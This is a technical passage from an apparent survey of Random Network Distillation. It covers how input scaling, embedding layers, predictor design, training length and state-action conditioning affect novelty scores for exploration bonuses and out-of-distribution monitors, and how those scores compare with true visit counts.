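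Nonlinear networks behave similarly. In the infinite-width formula of Zanger and colleagues, the expected score before training is 2κ(x, x), and the variance of each first-layer unit grows with ‖x‖². For ReLU networks of any width without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the score by exactly c². This is because a ReLU unit passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, so the output of every layer is multiplied by c in both networks, before and after training.

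If black pixels have the value zero and the images are not mean-centered, an image at half brightness gets a quarter of the original's score. A predictor that matches the target perfectly on one image then also matches it on every brighter or darker copy. Bias terms weaken this scaling, especially for inputs with small norms, and activation functions that level off, such as tanh, limit how much the score grows with brightness.

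### Rescaling the inputs

The usual remedy is to standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The units then cancel, because switching from meters to centimeters multiplies the value, the mean and the standard deviation by 100.

Burda and colleagues call this step "crucial" for RND because the frozen target cannot adjust to the data. They were mainly worried about inputs that vary too little. For example, if the target is g = 5 + 3a + 2b and both a and b stay between 0 and 0.001, the output stays between 5 and 5.005. A predictor that always returns 5 then has a squared error of at most 0.000025, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs both score almost zero.

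Their procedure has four steps:

1. Let an agent take random actions for a short time, and record the mean and standard deviation of every pixel.
2. Subtract the mean from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Clip the result to the range from −5 to 5.
4. Give the same normalized screen to the target and the predictor, and update the statistics as new screens arrive.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" explains why the frozen target needs normalized observations, and the reasoning is sound. But the paper reports no run without normalization, so its experiments do not show how much of RND's performance depends on it.

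Mismatched units are common outside video games. *BGA* (2026), a system for finding malicious patterns in encrypted network traffic, uses features such as a connection's duration, which may be thousands of milliseconds, and its packet count, which may be a single digit. Suppose durations routinely differ by 1,000 ms and an attack sends 80 packets where 8 would be normal. The ordinary difference in duration adds 1,000,000 to the squared distance between two connections, while the attack's extra packets add only 72² = 5,184. BGA rescales every feature so that its smallest training value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. This removes the mismatch, but a single extreme training value can squeeze all the others into a narrow range. If one training connection lasted 1,000,000 ms, every connection shorter than 10,000 ms would have a rescaled duration below 0.01.

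Standardization can also cause problems when a feature doesn't vary. In the two-feature example, b has a standard deviation of zero, so the division is undefined. Software usually avoids this by setting a minimum standard deviation, say 0.001. Any b above 0.005 then exceeds 5 after the division and is clipped to 5. As a result, a slightly wrong sensor reading and a wildly wrong one both score 25, and that score depends only on the clipping limit.

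Running statistics cause another problem because when the mean and standard deviation change, the same screen is normalized to different values, which changes the target's output. An exploring agent can tolerate this because its predictor keeps training. But a monitor that updates its statistics during deployment could miss a gradual shift. If a camera lens slowly darkens, the running mean falls with it, and the normalized images still look ordinary. BGA computes its minimum and maximum from the training data alone and applies them unchanged to test data, which is safer for a detector.

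### Rescaling the score and the initial weights

Burda and colleagues also rescale the bonus, because its size differs between games and over time. They divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's accumulated bonuses. Nikulin and colleagues divide the score by the running standard deviation of the RND training loss, which they record while training the predictor and then freeze.

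Such a division can make a weight or threshold easier to carry over from one task to another, but it worked only partly for Nikulin and colleagues, who still had to tune the weight of the penalty for each of 18 datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots. The best values ranged from 0.1 to 25 across all the datasets, and from 0.1 to 6 for the half-cheetah robot alone. On two datasets the best value was 25, the largest the researchers tried, so the optimum may be higher. To get satisfactory results in all domains, a user would have to try at least five trained policies in the environment.

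The right weight depends on the score, the size of the rewards, and how cautious the agent needs to be with a particular dataset, so the score accounts for only part of this range.

The size of the random initial weights also affects the score. In the linear formula, making σ ten times larger multiplies the expected score by 100. Ciosek and colleagues varied the initialization scale from 0.01 to 10 and found their results roughly stable within one order of magnitude. A designer therefore does not have to choose the scale exactly, but the results may not hold if the scale is wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

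A method can be insensitive to the initialization scale and still be very sensitive to mismatched units. The initialization scale affects all features together, so in the linear model adjusting it does not change how inputs are ranked. Recording one feature in centimeters instead of meters enlarges that feature relative to the rest.

### Setting the distance at which inputs count as different

Even when every feature is on the same scale, the random target network implicitly sets how far apart two inputs must be to count as different. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*. They trained ordinary RND on points around a circle. The empty middle of the circle got low scores that overlapped with those on the circle itself, because the predictor matched the target closely there too.

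They replace the target network with random cosine waves. Output head j returns

g_j(x) = √2 cos(ω_j · x + b_j),

where b_j is a random shift and the entries of ω_j are random numbers with standard deviation 1/α. The similarity of the target's values at x and x′, averaged over random draws, is then exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2α²). The designer sets α, the length scale, directly. The average squared value of each wave is 1 everywhere, so the target's part of the error no longer grows with input length. The predictor's part can still grow, because the predictor remains an ordinary network.

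In the earlier calculation with one training point and t = 0.9, the variance was 0.19 for k = 0.9 and 1.63 for k = 0.1. With the cosine target, k is the target's similarity, which depends on α. For a test point at distance 1, k is about 0.9 when α = 2.2 and about 0.1 when α = 0.47. The same point, with the same training data, therefore looks more than eight times as novel with the smaller α.

The length scale α can be too short as well as too long. On a dataset of two interlocking crescents, Jeong and colleagues found that a small α gave sharply localized but noisy scores, while a large α blurred the boundary between the crescents and the empty space around them. The exact shape of the similarity function mattered much less. They found no systematic differences between the results of four functions with α = 0.5.

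To choose α, they standardize every feature, compute the median distance r between pairs of training inputs, and set α = cr. With c = 1/2, two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of exp(−2), or about 0.14. They tried this on 17 datasets of simulated robot locomotion:

| Values of c to try | Datasets where one of them did about as well as the best α from a full search |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 of 17 |
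| 1/2, 1/3 | 14 of 17 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 | 17 of 17 |

The rule narrows the search considerably, but someone still has to find out which of the three values works. The table reports the trained agent's performance, not how accurately the score detects unfamiliar inputs. The main comparison has the same limitation. Across 18 locomotion datasets, agents with the cosine target averaged 87.8 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, against 82.5 with ordinary RND. Jeong and colleagues tuned both α and the penalty weight for each dataset and took the baseline results from earlier papers, so part of the gain may come from having an extra setting to tune.

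Noise in the inputs makes the choice harder. Suppose an observation contains q features of pure noise with standard deviation σ. Jeong and colleagues calculate that two observations of the same underlying state have an average similarity of

(1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−q/2).

For σ = 0.1 and α = 1, one noisy feature leaves the similarity at 0.99, but a hundred reduce it to 0.37. Standardizing can make this worse because it gives pure noise the same variance as useful information. For example, with 4 informative features and 100 noisy ones, all standardized, and α at half the median distance, two observations of the same state have a similarity of about 0.15. Two observations of different states have a similarity of about 0.14, so the target barely distinguishes a repeat visit from a new state.

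Jeong and colleagues suggest a longer length scale for the noisy features than for the informative ones. This works if the designer knows which features are noise. They propose looking for noisy features in repeated observations of the same state or in deliberately altered copies of an input.

### Raw inputs or embeddings

A trained model has learned to separate useful features from noise, at least for its own task, so giving RND the model's embedding h(x) instead of the raw input x can remove a lot of irrelevant variation. If h doesn't depend on the brightness of a room, turning on a lamp won't raise the score. Römer and colleagues, whose robot monitor scores policy embeddings, also point out that a pretrained encoder lets them train RND on a small dataset.

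But RND cannot recover anything the embedding discards. If h(x) = h(x′), the two inputs get the same score, however large the predictor is or however many heads it has. For example, an encoder that sorts red blocks from blue ones might reduce each image to a single number, the amount of red minus the amount of blue. A person's hand beside a red block hardly changes this number, so the image gets nearly the same score as an ordinary red block. On raw pixels, the hand might have raised the score.

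Ordinary training can remove features that would reveal novelty. Suppose the encoder's first layer is linear and receives the pair (a, b), with b always zero in training. As in the first example, the weights on b get no gradient from the task. Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes 0.001% of a weight, less than 1% of it remains after 500,000 steps. A new input with b = 1 then has almost the same embedding as one with the same a and b = 0.

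Jeong and colleagues make a related point about pretrained features, which come with a similarity measure that reflects the pretraining task. This helps when the differences the model learned to ignore in pretraining are also irrelevant to the monitor, but it gives the designer no direct control over the length scale.

A designer who chooses embeddings also has to choose a layer. Several recent studies compare layers for other OOD detectors:

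- *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) looks for unfamiliar objects in images pixel by pixel, using the 24-layer image model DINOv2. Layers 16 and 21 worked best. Layers 1, 6 and 12 did worse, and so did the final layer.
- *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The measure is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. For two versions of CLIP, adding randomly chosen intermediate layers improved this figure by more than 12 percentage points over the last layer on most test sets. The gain depended strongly on which layers the random draw included.
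- *DUO* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. With a set of small photographs in 100 categories as the familiar data, middle layers of the decoder gave the strongest signal, and the output layer was much weaker.
- *Catalyst* (2026) uses image classifiers and favors a late layer. Activation statistics from early layers overlapped for familiar and unfamiliar images, while the last stage before pooling separated them best on every dataset and architecture in the comparison.

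Catalyst conflicts with the other studies less than it seems to. Its best layer still comes before the model averages over image positions and assigns a class, so it contains more detail than the final output. Early layers do poorly in both Catalyst and the DINOv2 study, probably because edges and textures occur in familiar and unfamiliar images alike. The CLIP gains were largest on a dataset of textures and one of plants and animals, where fine detail matters, which suggests that the last layer had lost some of that detail.

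None of these detectors is RND, so the results indicate which layers contain useful information but not how well a random target would reveal it. They support trying a layer somewhat before the last one rather than assuming that the final embedding is best.

Embeddings need rescaling just as raw inputs do, since one coordinate may vary far more than the rest. An encoder that responds weakly to an unfamiliar image produces a short embedding. In a ReLU network without biases, halving the embedding's length cuts the score to a quarter, so a weak response lowers the score of an image that should score high. Dividing each embedding by its own length prevents this, but it also makes (1, 0) and (100, 0) identical. If length helps identify unfamiliar inputs, the designer has to monitor it separately.

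## How the predictor's size, training and wiring change the score

Even with well-scaled inputs and good features, the score depends on how the predictor learns. A predictor that cannot copy the target on its own training data leaves familiar inputs with high scores, while one that copies the target everywhere gives unfamiliar inputs low scores, so the monitor does not flag them.

### Too weak, or too good at generalizing

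In this example, the target is g = x² and the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1. The table gives the scores for three predictors: the best-fitting straight line, which is the constant 2/3; |x|, which a network with two ReLU units can represent; and x² itself.

| Predictor | x = 0 (training) | x = 1 (training) | x = 0.5 | x = 0.8 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.174 | 0.0007 | 11.1 |
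| \|x\| | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.026 | 4 |
| x² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The straight line is too simple to fit the data. It gives the unfamiliar input 0.8 a lower score than any training input, so no threshold could flag 0.8 without also flagging all the training data. The input 2 still scores higher than the training inputs, so a test with only distant inputs would not reveal the problem. The predictor x² fits the training data perfectly, but it also has no error anywhere else. Only |x| is useful for detection, because it fits the three training inputs and differs from the target elsewhere.

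Enlarging the predictor therefore fixes the first failure but can cause the second. The concentration proof requires a predictor large enough to represent the target, but a predictor that large could also match the target far from the data, giving unfamiliar inputs low scores. This second failure occurred in the two-feature example, where (100, 0) scored zero.

In Jeong and colleagues' circle experiment, some regions outside the circle got high scores but the empty middle did not, a failure they call overgeneralization. High scores in some regions without data are therefore not enough to show that the detector is reliable. They propose a stricter criterion. Every input within some distance r_in of a training input should score at most ε, and every input farther than a larger distance r_out from all training inputs should score at least γ, with γ above ε. The designer has to choose r_in, r_out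 and the distance measure.

They trace overgeneralization to the predictor and target together. The tangent-kernel similarities between the training inputs form a matrix, and each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of values over those inputs. The predictor learns patterns with large eigenvalues easily. If λᵢ is the eigenvalue of pattern i and qᵢ is the target's variance along it, the pattern contributes

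(λ/(λᵢ + λ))² qᵢ

to the remaining error, where λ is a small regularization constant. With λ = 0.1 and qᵢ = 1, an easy pattern with λᵢ = 9.9 contributes 0.0001 and a hard one with λᵢ = 0.1 contributes 0.25. A target that varies mainly along easy patterns leaves little error to detect. Jeong and colleagues expect this in standard RND, where both networks usually have the same architecture.

The formula covers only the training inputs, where a detector should have low error. Jeong and colleagues argue that the same structure governs the error on new inputs, and their two-dimensional examples fit this. But they haven't shown that this structure is the main cause of missed detections in large networks.

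### Can RND recognize actions outside a dataset?

Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, tried RND as the penalty on unrecorded actions in offline reinforcement learning and found that it performed poorly. To see why, they used walker2d-medium, a dataset of recordings of a simulated two-legged robot with mediocre skills. They kept each recorded state and altered the action in one of three ways:

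- drawing a new action uniformly from all possible actions
- adding Gaussian noise to the recorded action
- shuffling the recorded actions among the states

RND gave the altered actions nearly the same scores as the recorded ones. A conditional variational autoencoder distinguished them much better. This network compresses a state and an action into 12 numbers, then reconstructs the action from those numbers and the state. Its reconstruction error was mostly higher for altered actions and grew with the amount of noise. The results were similar for two other simulated robots.

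Rezaeifar and colleagues suggest that the problem is the type of data. RND was designed for images and discrete actions, and random convolutional networks are known to extract meaningful features from images. Random networks may not do the same for a robot's joint positions and continuous motor commands.

The paper doesn't give enough detail to judge whether its comparison of RND with an autoencoder was fair. It lists the autoencoder's layer sizes and training length, but not those of the RND networks. The autoencoder also received unnormalized observations. If RND did too, mismatched units may have contributed to RND's poor result.

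Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test on walker2d-medium with uniform random actions and added noise. RND separated these from the recorded actions about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks did. They also found that the predictor in the released code had two fewer layers than the target. A predictor too small to match the target could have caused the earlier failure, but they could not confirm this.

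Their result is good evidence that RND can work on continuous actions in at least some cases. It is weaker evidence about subtle cases, because the replication covered only one dataset and left out shuffled actions. A shuffled action is one that the robot took in a different state, so a detector has to recognize that the combination of state and action is new.

The performance of trained agents also supports Nikulin and colleagues. On Jeong and colleagues' 18 locomotion datasets, the same learning algorithm averaged 82.5 with an ordinary RND penalty and 16.2 without a penalty. A penalty that could not tell covered actions from uncovered ones would be unlikely to help this much.

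### Scores that an agent cannot minimize

Nikulin and colleagues also require that an agent be able to minimize the score by gradient descent, but this is not always possible. When the target network received the state and action joined into one list, the agent could not effectively minimize the score, even though the score distinguished recorded actions from altered ones.

For example, suppose the recorded action is 0. The score rises steadily from 0 at that action to 1 at an action of 0.2, then falls slowly to 0.8 at an action of 1. A threshold of 0.5 correctly flags every action between 0.1 and 1. But an agent that starts at 0.5 and adjusts its action to lower the score moves toward 1, away from the recorded action.

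This doesn't matter for a monitor that only reads the score. An agent that minimizes the score also tests it harder than random actions do. If the score is wrongly low in one small region, a few thousand random actions may all miss that region, while gradient descent can lead the agent into it.

### Four ways to combine a state and an action

The remedy was to change how the networks combine the state s with the action a. Nikulin and colleagues compared four schemes:

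- *Concatenation* joins s and a into one list. The first layer then computes W_s s + W_a a + b, so the state and the action each add their own contribution.
- *Gating* computes features from each input and multiplies them entry by entry, for example tanh(W₁a + b₁) ⊙ (W₂s + b₂). The first factor lies between −1 and 1, so it can shrink a feature, switch it off or reverse its sign.
- *Bilinear conditioning* computes sᵀW_k a for each unit k, plus linear terms. Every product of a state feature and an action feature gets its own weight.
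- *Feature-wise linear modulation* (FiLM) uses one input, z, to scale and shift hidden units h computed from the other: γ(z) ⊙ h + β(z).

Multiplication can make new combinations easier to detect. Suppose s is 1 on a dry floor and −1 on a wet one, and a is 1 for driving fast and −1 for driving slowly. The recordings include both speeds on a dry floor but only slow driving on a wet one. If both networks simply add a function of s to a function of a, the copying error e has the same form, and

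e(wet, fast) = e(wet, slow) + e(dry, fast) − e(dry, slow).

Training brings all three terms on the right to zero, so driving fast on a wet floor also gets a score of zero. If both networks are instead linear in the four features 1, s, a and sa, training does not change the score for "wet, fast", because its feature vector, (1, −1, 1, −1), is perpendicular to the vectors of all three recorded combinations.

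Real networks with concatenation are not purely additive, because their later layers are nonlinear. But the target's weights are random, so chance determines how strongly its output depends on the combination.

To compare predictors, Nikulin and colleagues kept FiLM in the target and varied only the predictor. The averages leave out the half-cheetah datasets:

| How the predictor combines state and action | Average score over three seeds |
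|---|---|
| Concatenation | 89.6 |
| Gating | 67.3 |
| Bilinear | 99.9 |
| FiLM | 95.0 |

Concatenation in the predictor did reasonably well, which suggests that the main obstacle was concatenation in the target. The 4.9-point difference between bilinear conditioning and FiLM may be noise. In Jeong and colleagues' results for the same kinds of robot, the standard deviation of the RND agent's score across seeds ranges from 0.5 to 22.8 points, depending on the dataset. Gating trailed by more than 20 points, which is harder to explain by chance.

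Jeong and colleagues also compared the multiplicative schemes on two-dimensional datasets with shapes such as spirals and crescents. Gating again did poorly, because its scores varied mostly along the coordinate axes and did not follow curved data well. Bilinear predictors produced sharp and often unstable distortions, while FiLM gave smoother scores that followed the data better.

This reverses the order of the best two schemes, but the experiments differ. Jeong and colleagues judged maps of the score, while Nikulin and colleagues measured how well agents performed. Jeong and colleagues also used an ordinary target and put FiLM only in the predictor, an arrangement they attribute to Nikulin and colleagues, but the final design of Nikulin and colleagues has FiLM in the target. Someone building a detector should therefore try both schemes rather than assume the bilinear one is better because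 its agents scored higher.

Bilinear conditioning also needs more weights. With 17 state features, 6 action features and 256 units, a bilinear layer needs 17 × 6 × 256 = 26,112 weights for the products alone, while a concatenation layer needs (17 + 6) × 256 = 5,888. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, a later paper that introduced a method with several targets, kept the general setup of Nikulin and colleagues' agent for its offline experiments.

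### How large the predictor should be

Ciosek and colleagues advise giving the predictor more layers than the target, so that it can copy the target on familiar data. Nikulin and colleagues warn that when the state consists of only a few numbers, larger predictors sometimes overgeneralize and match the target on unfamiliar inputs too. Both can be right, because an image-based predictor may need extra layers just to fit its training data, while one that receives 17 numbers may fit its data without them.

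In theory, widening an already wide network barely changes its kernels, because they are approaching their infinite-width limit, but adding layers changes the kernels and therefore how the predictor generalizes.

Jeong and colleagues found that width had little effect. They trained two-layer predictors with 16, 32 and 64 units per layer on 150 points forming two crescents. The correlation between the actual scores and those predicted by the kernel formula was nearly the same at all three widths. In another test, maps of the score for widths from 32 to 256 differed mainly in smoothness. All these predictors copied the cosine target on two-dimensional inputs, so the experiments don't show what happens with an ordinary random target or with images. Jeong and colleagues expect that higher-dimensional inputs may need wider networks.

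The number of output heads made more difference to the score. The correlation with the formula rose from about 0.65 with 4 heads to about 0.97 with 64. Trained agents performed about the same with 32, 64 and 128 heads, averaging 86.7, 86.0 and 87.7 across three locomotion datasets.

Researchers also disagree about whether the two networks should have the same architecture. Zanger and colleagues' exact match with an ensemble requires it. But *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* lists identical architectures among the common practices that can lead to inconsistent bonuses, and Jeong and colleagues' analysis also suggests a drawback to using them.

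The x² example suggests why a mismatch can either help or hurt. The constant 2/3 and |x| both differ in form from the target, but only |x| can fit the training data. A designer who wants the predictor and target to have different architectures could start with a predictor that fits the familiar data well, then make the target harder to extrapolate. Removing layers from the predictor instead risks the failure that Nikulin and colleagues suspect in the earlier experiment.

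### How long to train

More training lowers the scores of familiar inputs, but it can also lower those of unfamiliar ones. The infinite-width equations give the expected size of both effects. Suppose there is one training input and one unfamiliar input, with a similarity of 0.5 under both kernels. When training has removed a fraction p of the copying error on the training input, that input's expected score is (1 − p)² times its starting value, and the unfamiliar input's expected score is 1 − 0.5p + 0.25p² times its own starting value.

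| Error removed on the training input | Remaining score, training input | Remaining score, unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 25% | 81% |
| 90% | 1% | 75% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 75% |

In this calculation, long training does not harm detection. The unfamiliar input's score falls by a quarter and then levels off, because hardly any training error remains to drive further changes. Stopping early would only leave the familiar input with a higher score. Overgeneralization here comes from the kernels, not the number of training steps. In finite networks, though, the kernels change during training, so a very long run could still improve or worsen generalization.

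Long training does more harm when the score has to reflect visit counts. The earlier visit-count calculation assumed short training. With ten times as much training, the score falls to 14% of its initial value after one visit, about 0.005% after five, and practically zero after twenty. More visits still give a lower score, but a small error elsewhere in the network can easily hide the difference between five and twenty visits.

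This agrees with *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, which reports that frequently and rarely visited states become hard to tell apart, particularly after many updates to the predictor. It may therefore help to stop training the predictor earlier when it is used for an exploration bonus than when it is used only to separate covered inputs from uncovered ones.

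The number of passes over the data doesn't by itself show how much a predictor has been trained. Jeong and colleagues trained their offline predictors for 100 passes, but with a learning rate of 0.000001, 300 times lower than in their online experiments. Running 100 passes with a more typical learning rate would train the predictor much more heavily.

### Training that continues while the agent acts

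An exploring agent keeps finding new states, so its predictor has to keep learning. In the system described in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), workers send observations to a shared buffer that holds 512,000 entries, and the predictor trains continuously on random batches of 128. A coordinator periodically fetches the latest weights and uses them to score new states.

The score can therefore lag behind what the agent has seen. It can also rise again for old states. If the buffer discards its oldest entries, as such buffers usually do, the predictor stops training on states from early in the run and may get worse at matching the target's output on them.

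A network that has trained for a long time can also become slow to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. If the predictor loses plasticity, new states keep high scores after many visits, as they do when the predictor is too weak. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) introduces an exploration method related to RND that regularizes the trained networks to prevent this. In its experiments, both this regularization and the use of many random targets were important for reliable exploration. The paper also concludes that small choices in the random target and the optimization can substantially affect the result.

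Continued training helps only if the same inputs come back. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested RND in a grid world where some cells show random pixels. When the predictor received the agent's row and column, its error fell with repeated visits, much like a count bonus. When it received the pixels, every visit to a random cell produced a new input and the error stayed high. A larger predictor or longer training could not have made those pixels familiar in advance.

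Continuing to train the predictor during deployment is risky for a monitor, even when everything works as intended. Suppose a robot's camera develops a fault and the predictor trains on every new image. If each image lowers the score as much as one visit does in the short-training calculation, the faulty view's score will fall to about 14% of its original value after ten images. If the monitor misses the fault at first, it is then even less likely to detect it later. The operator can avoid this by freezing the predictor during deployment and retraining it once someone has checked the new data.

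### What to check on held-out familiar data

A practitioner can catch a weak predictor without any examples of real novelty by setting aside some familiar recordings before training, then computing the average score on the training data and the held-out data, both before and after training. Whole recordings are better than single frames for this, because neighboring frames are nearly identical and would make the test too easy.

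If the average score on the training data falls only from 2.0 to 1.5, the predictor has barely learned to copy the target. More training may fix this. If the score levels off while still high, a lower learning rate or a larger predictor may help.

Low scores on held-out data do not show that the detector works, since the predictor x² would pass that test perfectly. One can check for overgeneralization by adding noise of several sizes to the held-out data or shuffling its actions among states, as Rezaeifar and colleagues did. One can also leave a familiar condition, such as one color of block, out of training and see whether its score is higher. If the inputs have a sensible measure of distance, plotting the score against the distance to the nearest training input gives a rough version of Jeong and colleagues' criterion.

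| Training data | Held-out familiar data | Altered or omitted data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The predictor is too weak or has not trained enough |
| Low | High | High | There are too few training data, or the score reacts to irrelevant differences |
| Low | Low | Low | The predictor overgeneralizes, or the features hide the change |
| Low | Low | High | The detector works for this kind of change |

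"High" here means close to the score before training. The comparison is worth repeating with several random pairs of networks, since a single pair can do well or badly by luck. A good result applies only to the alterations tested. For example, a detector that detects random actions may still miss shuffled ones, and neither test covers a broken camera.

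## Tests against known visit counts

Researchers can test whether unfamiliar inputs tend to score higher than familiar ones by altering or leaving out data. To check the score of a single input, they need to know how familiar that input is. Small simulated worlds make this possible because the simulator can record how often an agent has visited each state.

Visit counts measure how familiar each state is, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark only labels one collection of images familiar and another unfamiliar. Those labels depend on who chose the collections. A score that ranks every unfamiliar image above every familiar one gets an AUROC of 1, even if it varies widely among the familiar images. With visit counts, one can also check how fast the score falls as visits increase and whether states with equal counts get similar scores.

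### Why the bonus should fall as 1/√n

Suppose an action gives a random reward with standard deviation σ. The average of n independent rewards has variance nσ²/n² = σ²/n, so it typically differs from the true mean by about σ/√n. A bonus of c/√n therefore shrinks at the same rate as the likely error in the agent's estimate.

For example, let c = 1. Action A has averaged 0.5 over 100 tries and action B has averaged 0.4 over four. With the bonus, A is worth 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and B is worth 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the agent tries B. If B's average stays at 0.4, its total falls to 0.6 once B has been tried 25 times, and the agent goes back to A.

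Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) point out in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that count-based bonuses lead to near-optimal policies even in highly random environments, while bonuses based on prediction errors have no such guarantee. The argument for a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the visit count, depends on that randomness. If an action always has the same outcome, one try reveals it, so a bonus that vanishes after one visit may work just as well.

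Nothing in RND makes its score fall as 1/√n. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* explains why using a target that returns a random value with variance σ² on each visit. After n visits, the best predictor returns the average of the n values, and its expected squared distance from the true mean is σ²/n. The rest of the score measures the discrepancy between the actual predictor and the best one. RND's target returns the same value every time, so σ²/n is zero and the score depends entirely on how training proceeds and how the predictor generalizes from other inputs.

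### Counting handwritten digits

In their digit test, Burda and colleagues used the number of training images of a digit in place of a visit count. Zeros stand for states the agent has seen many times, and the other digit stands for rare states. Burda and colleagues averaged the error over ten random seeds and plotted it against the number of training images on a logarithmic scale, and it falls as that number grows.

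The test images were new, so the predictor must have generalized from similar images. This is encouraging, since a camera never records exactly the same image twice. But scores can fall on average and still be unreliable for individual images. Suppose scores average 0.010 for a digit with few training images and 0.008 for one with many, both with a standard deviation of 0.004. If the scores follow bell curves, a random image of the rarer digit scores higher than a random image of the more common one only about 64% of the time.

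Averaging over seeds also hides the differences between pairs of networks, and a user normally has only one pair. The curves do not cover a digit that is absent from training, because a logarithmic axis cannot show zero.

### Grid cells and taxis

Lobel and colleagues compared each method's bonus with the true visit counts of individual states in a 42 × 42 grid. The agent started in the bottom left corner and received a reward of 1 if it reached the top right within 150 steps. The networks received 84 × 84 images of the grid, while the simulator recorded the visit counts. After 100,000 interactions, the researchers plotted the bonuses against 1/√n, where n is a state's true visit count.

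"Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning" compares RND with two methods designed to estimate visit counts. The first is the paper's own coin-flip network, which learns from random labels so that its output approximates 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. The second is PixelCNN, a network that assigns a probability to every image.

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) explains how to get a count from such probabilities. Let p be the probability of an image and p′ its probability after the network trains on that image once more. If the network simply recorded frequencies, an image that occurred N times among M would have p = N/M and p′ = (N + 1)/(M + 1). Solving for N gives

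N = p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p).

If an image accounts for three of the ten seen so far, p = 0.3, p′ ≈ 0.364 and the formula gives a count of 3. If the network learns only half as much from the extra image, p′ is about 0.332 and the formula gives 6.3. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the learning rate, a weakness that Lobel and colleagues also point out.

In the grid world, PixelCNN's bonus was on the wrong scale and was the same for states visited once and states visited 25 times. The coin-flip network's bonus followed the true values closely. RND's bonus followed the trend better than PixelCNN's, but it varied much more than the coin-flip network's among states with the same visit count. At high counts, RND's bonus also fell faster than 1/√n.

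The fast decline may partly come from squaring the copying error. If the error fell as 1/√n, it would be 20% of its one-visit value after 25 visits, but its square would be 4%. Taking the square root of the score would correct this without changing how states rank, but scores would still vary between states with equal counts, which is the more serious problem for anyone estimating counts from the score.

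The comparison favors the coin-flip network in some ways. Its designers ran the test, it is trained to estimate the quantity on the horizontal axis, and it trains more often on rare states. RND's score has no natural unit, so it can be fairly judged only by its trend and variation. The data could also differ between methods if each one guides its own agent.

A second experiment removed that last difference by letting a random policy choose every action. Lobel and colleagues used image versions of Taxi, a game in which a cab picks up and delivers a passenger, and trained each method once per interaction for 200,000 interactions. The policy reached about 900 different states on a 5 × 5 map and about 6,500 on a 10 × 10 map, averaging roughly 222 and 31 visits per state. The coin-flip network was again more accurate than RND and PixelCNN, so differences in where each agent went probably don't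 fully explain the grid-world result.

In a further test with heavier training, Lobel and colleagues replaced their network's random labels with zeros. Because the network includes a frozen random part, this change turns its training into a form of random network distillation. States visited more than once got almost no bonus, while states visited exactly once formed two clusters, one with high bonuses and one with low. Lobel and colleagues suspect that the network had already trained on the states in the low cluster, which would mean the bonus showed little more than whether the network had trained on a state.

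### When actions sometimes fail

Inaccurate counts did not hurt RND's exploration in the basic grid world, where it earned about as much reward as the coin-flip network. That world is deterministic, so the agent has little to gain from trying the same thing again.

Lobel and colleagues then replaced some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones. They lengthened the episodes to keep the number of actions the agent chose constant, for example from 150 to 300 steps when half the actions were random. The coin-flip agent's advantage over RND was larger in the noisier versions. They saw the same pattern in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they varied the probability that the game repeats the previous action. The two methods performed similarly at the usual probability of 0.25, but the coin-flip agent did better at higher probabilities.

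This type of noise makes plans fail, but it does not make RND's target random or fill the screen with static. Suppose half the actions are random choices among four directions, and a promising route needs five correct moves in a row. Each move goes as planned with probability 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, so an attempt succeeds about 9.5% of the time, and the agent needs about ten attempts on average. After ten visits, a bonus of 1/√n is still 32% of its one-visit value. In the earlier short-training calculation, the RND score would by then be about 14% of its initial value, and longer training would reduce it further.

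The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the experiment measured rewards rather than the accuracy of the bonus under noise. RND's settings also came from earlier work on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so they may not suit the noisier versions of the game.

### Random observations

Random images cause a different problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the motivation for RND to an experiment in which an agent had a "remote control" for a noisy television. RND's fixed target removes randomness from the label, but each new frame of static is a new input with its own correct output.

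The infinite-width theory gives an idea of how familiar static can become. Suppose any two frames have similarity k under both kernels, and each frame has similarity 1 with itself. After full training on n frames, the expected score of a new frame, as a share of its score before training, is

1 − nk²/(1 − k + nk).

For k = 0.5, this is 75% after one frame, 55% after ten and 50% after a thousand. The predictor learns what the frames have in common, but not what is unique to the next one. Assuming equal similarity is reasonable for large images and a moderate number of frames. Once the number of frames approaches the number of pixels (7,056 for an 84 × 84 image), small differences in similarity start to matter and the score can fall further.

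In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2023) tested RND in a 3D maze where the agent had to find a red box. The agent could choose at any moment to "watch TV", which replaced its view with a fresh image of white noise. At selected moments in an episode, RND scored the noise higher than both ordinary walls and the red box. The RND agent did no better than an agent with no bonus, which averaged about 0.85 out of 1.

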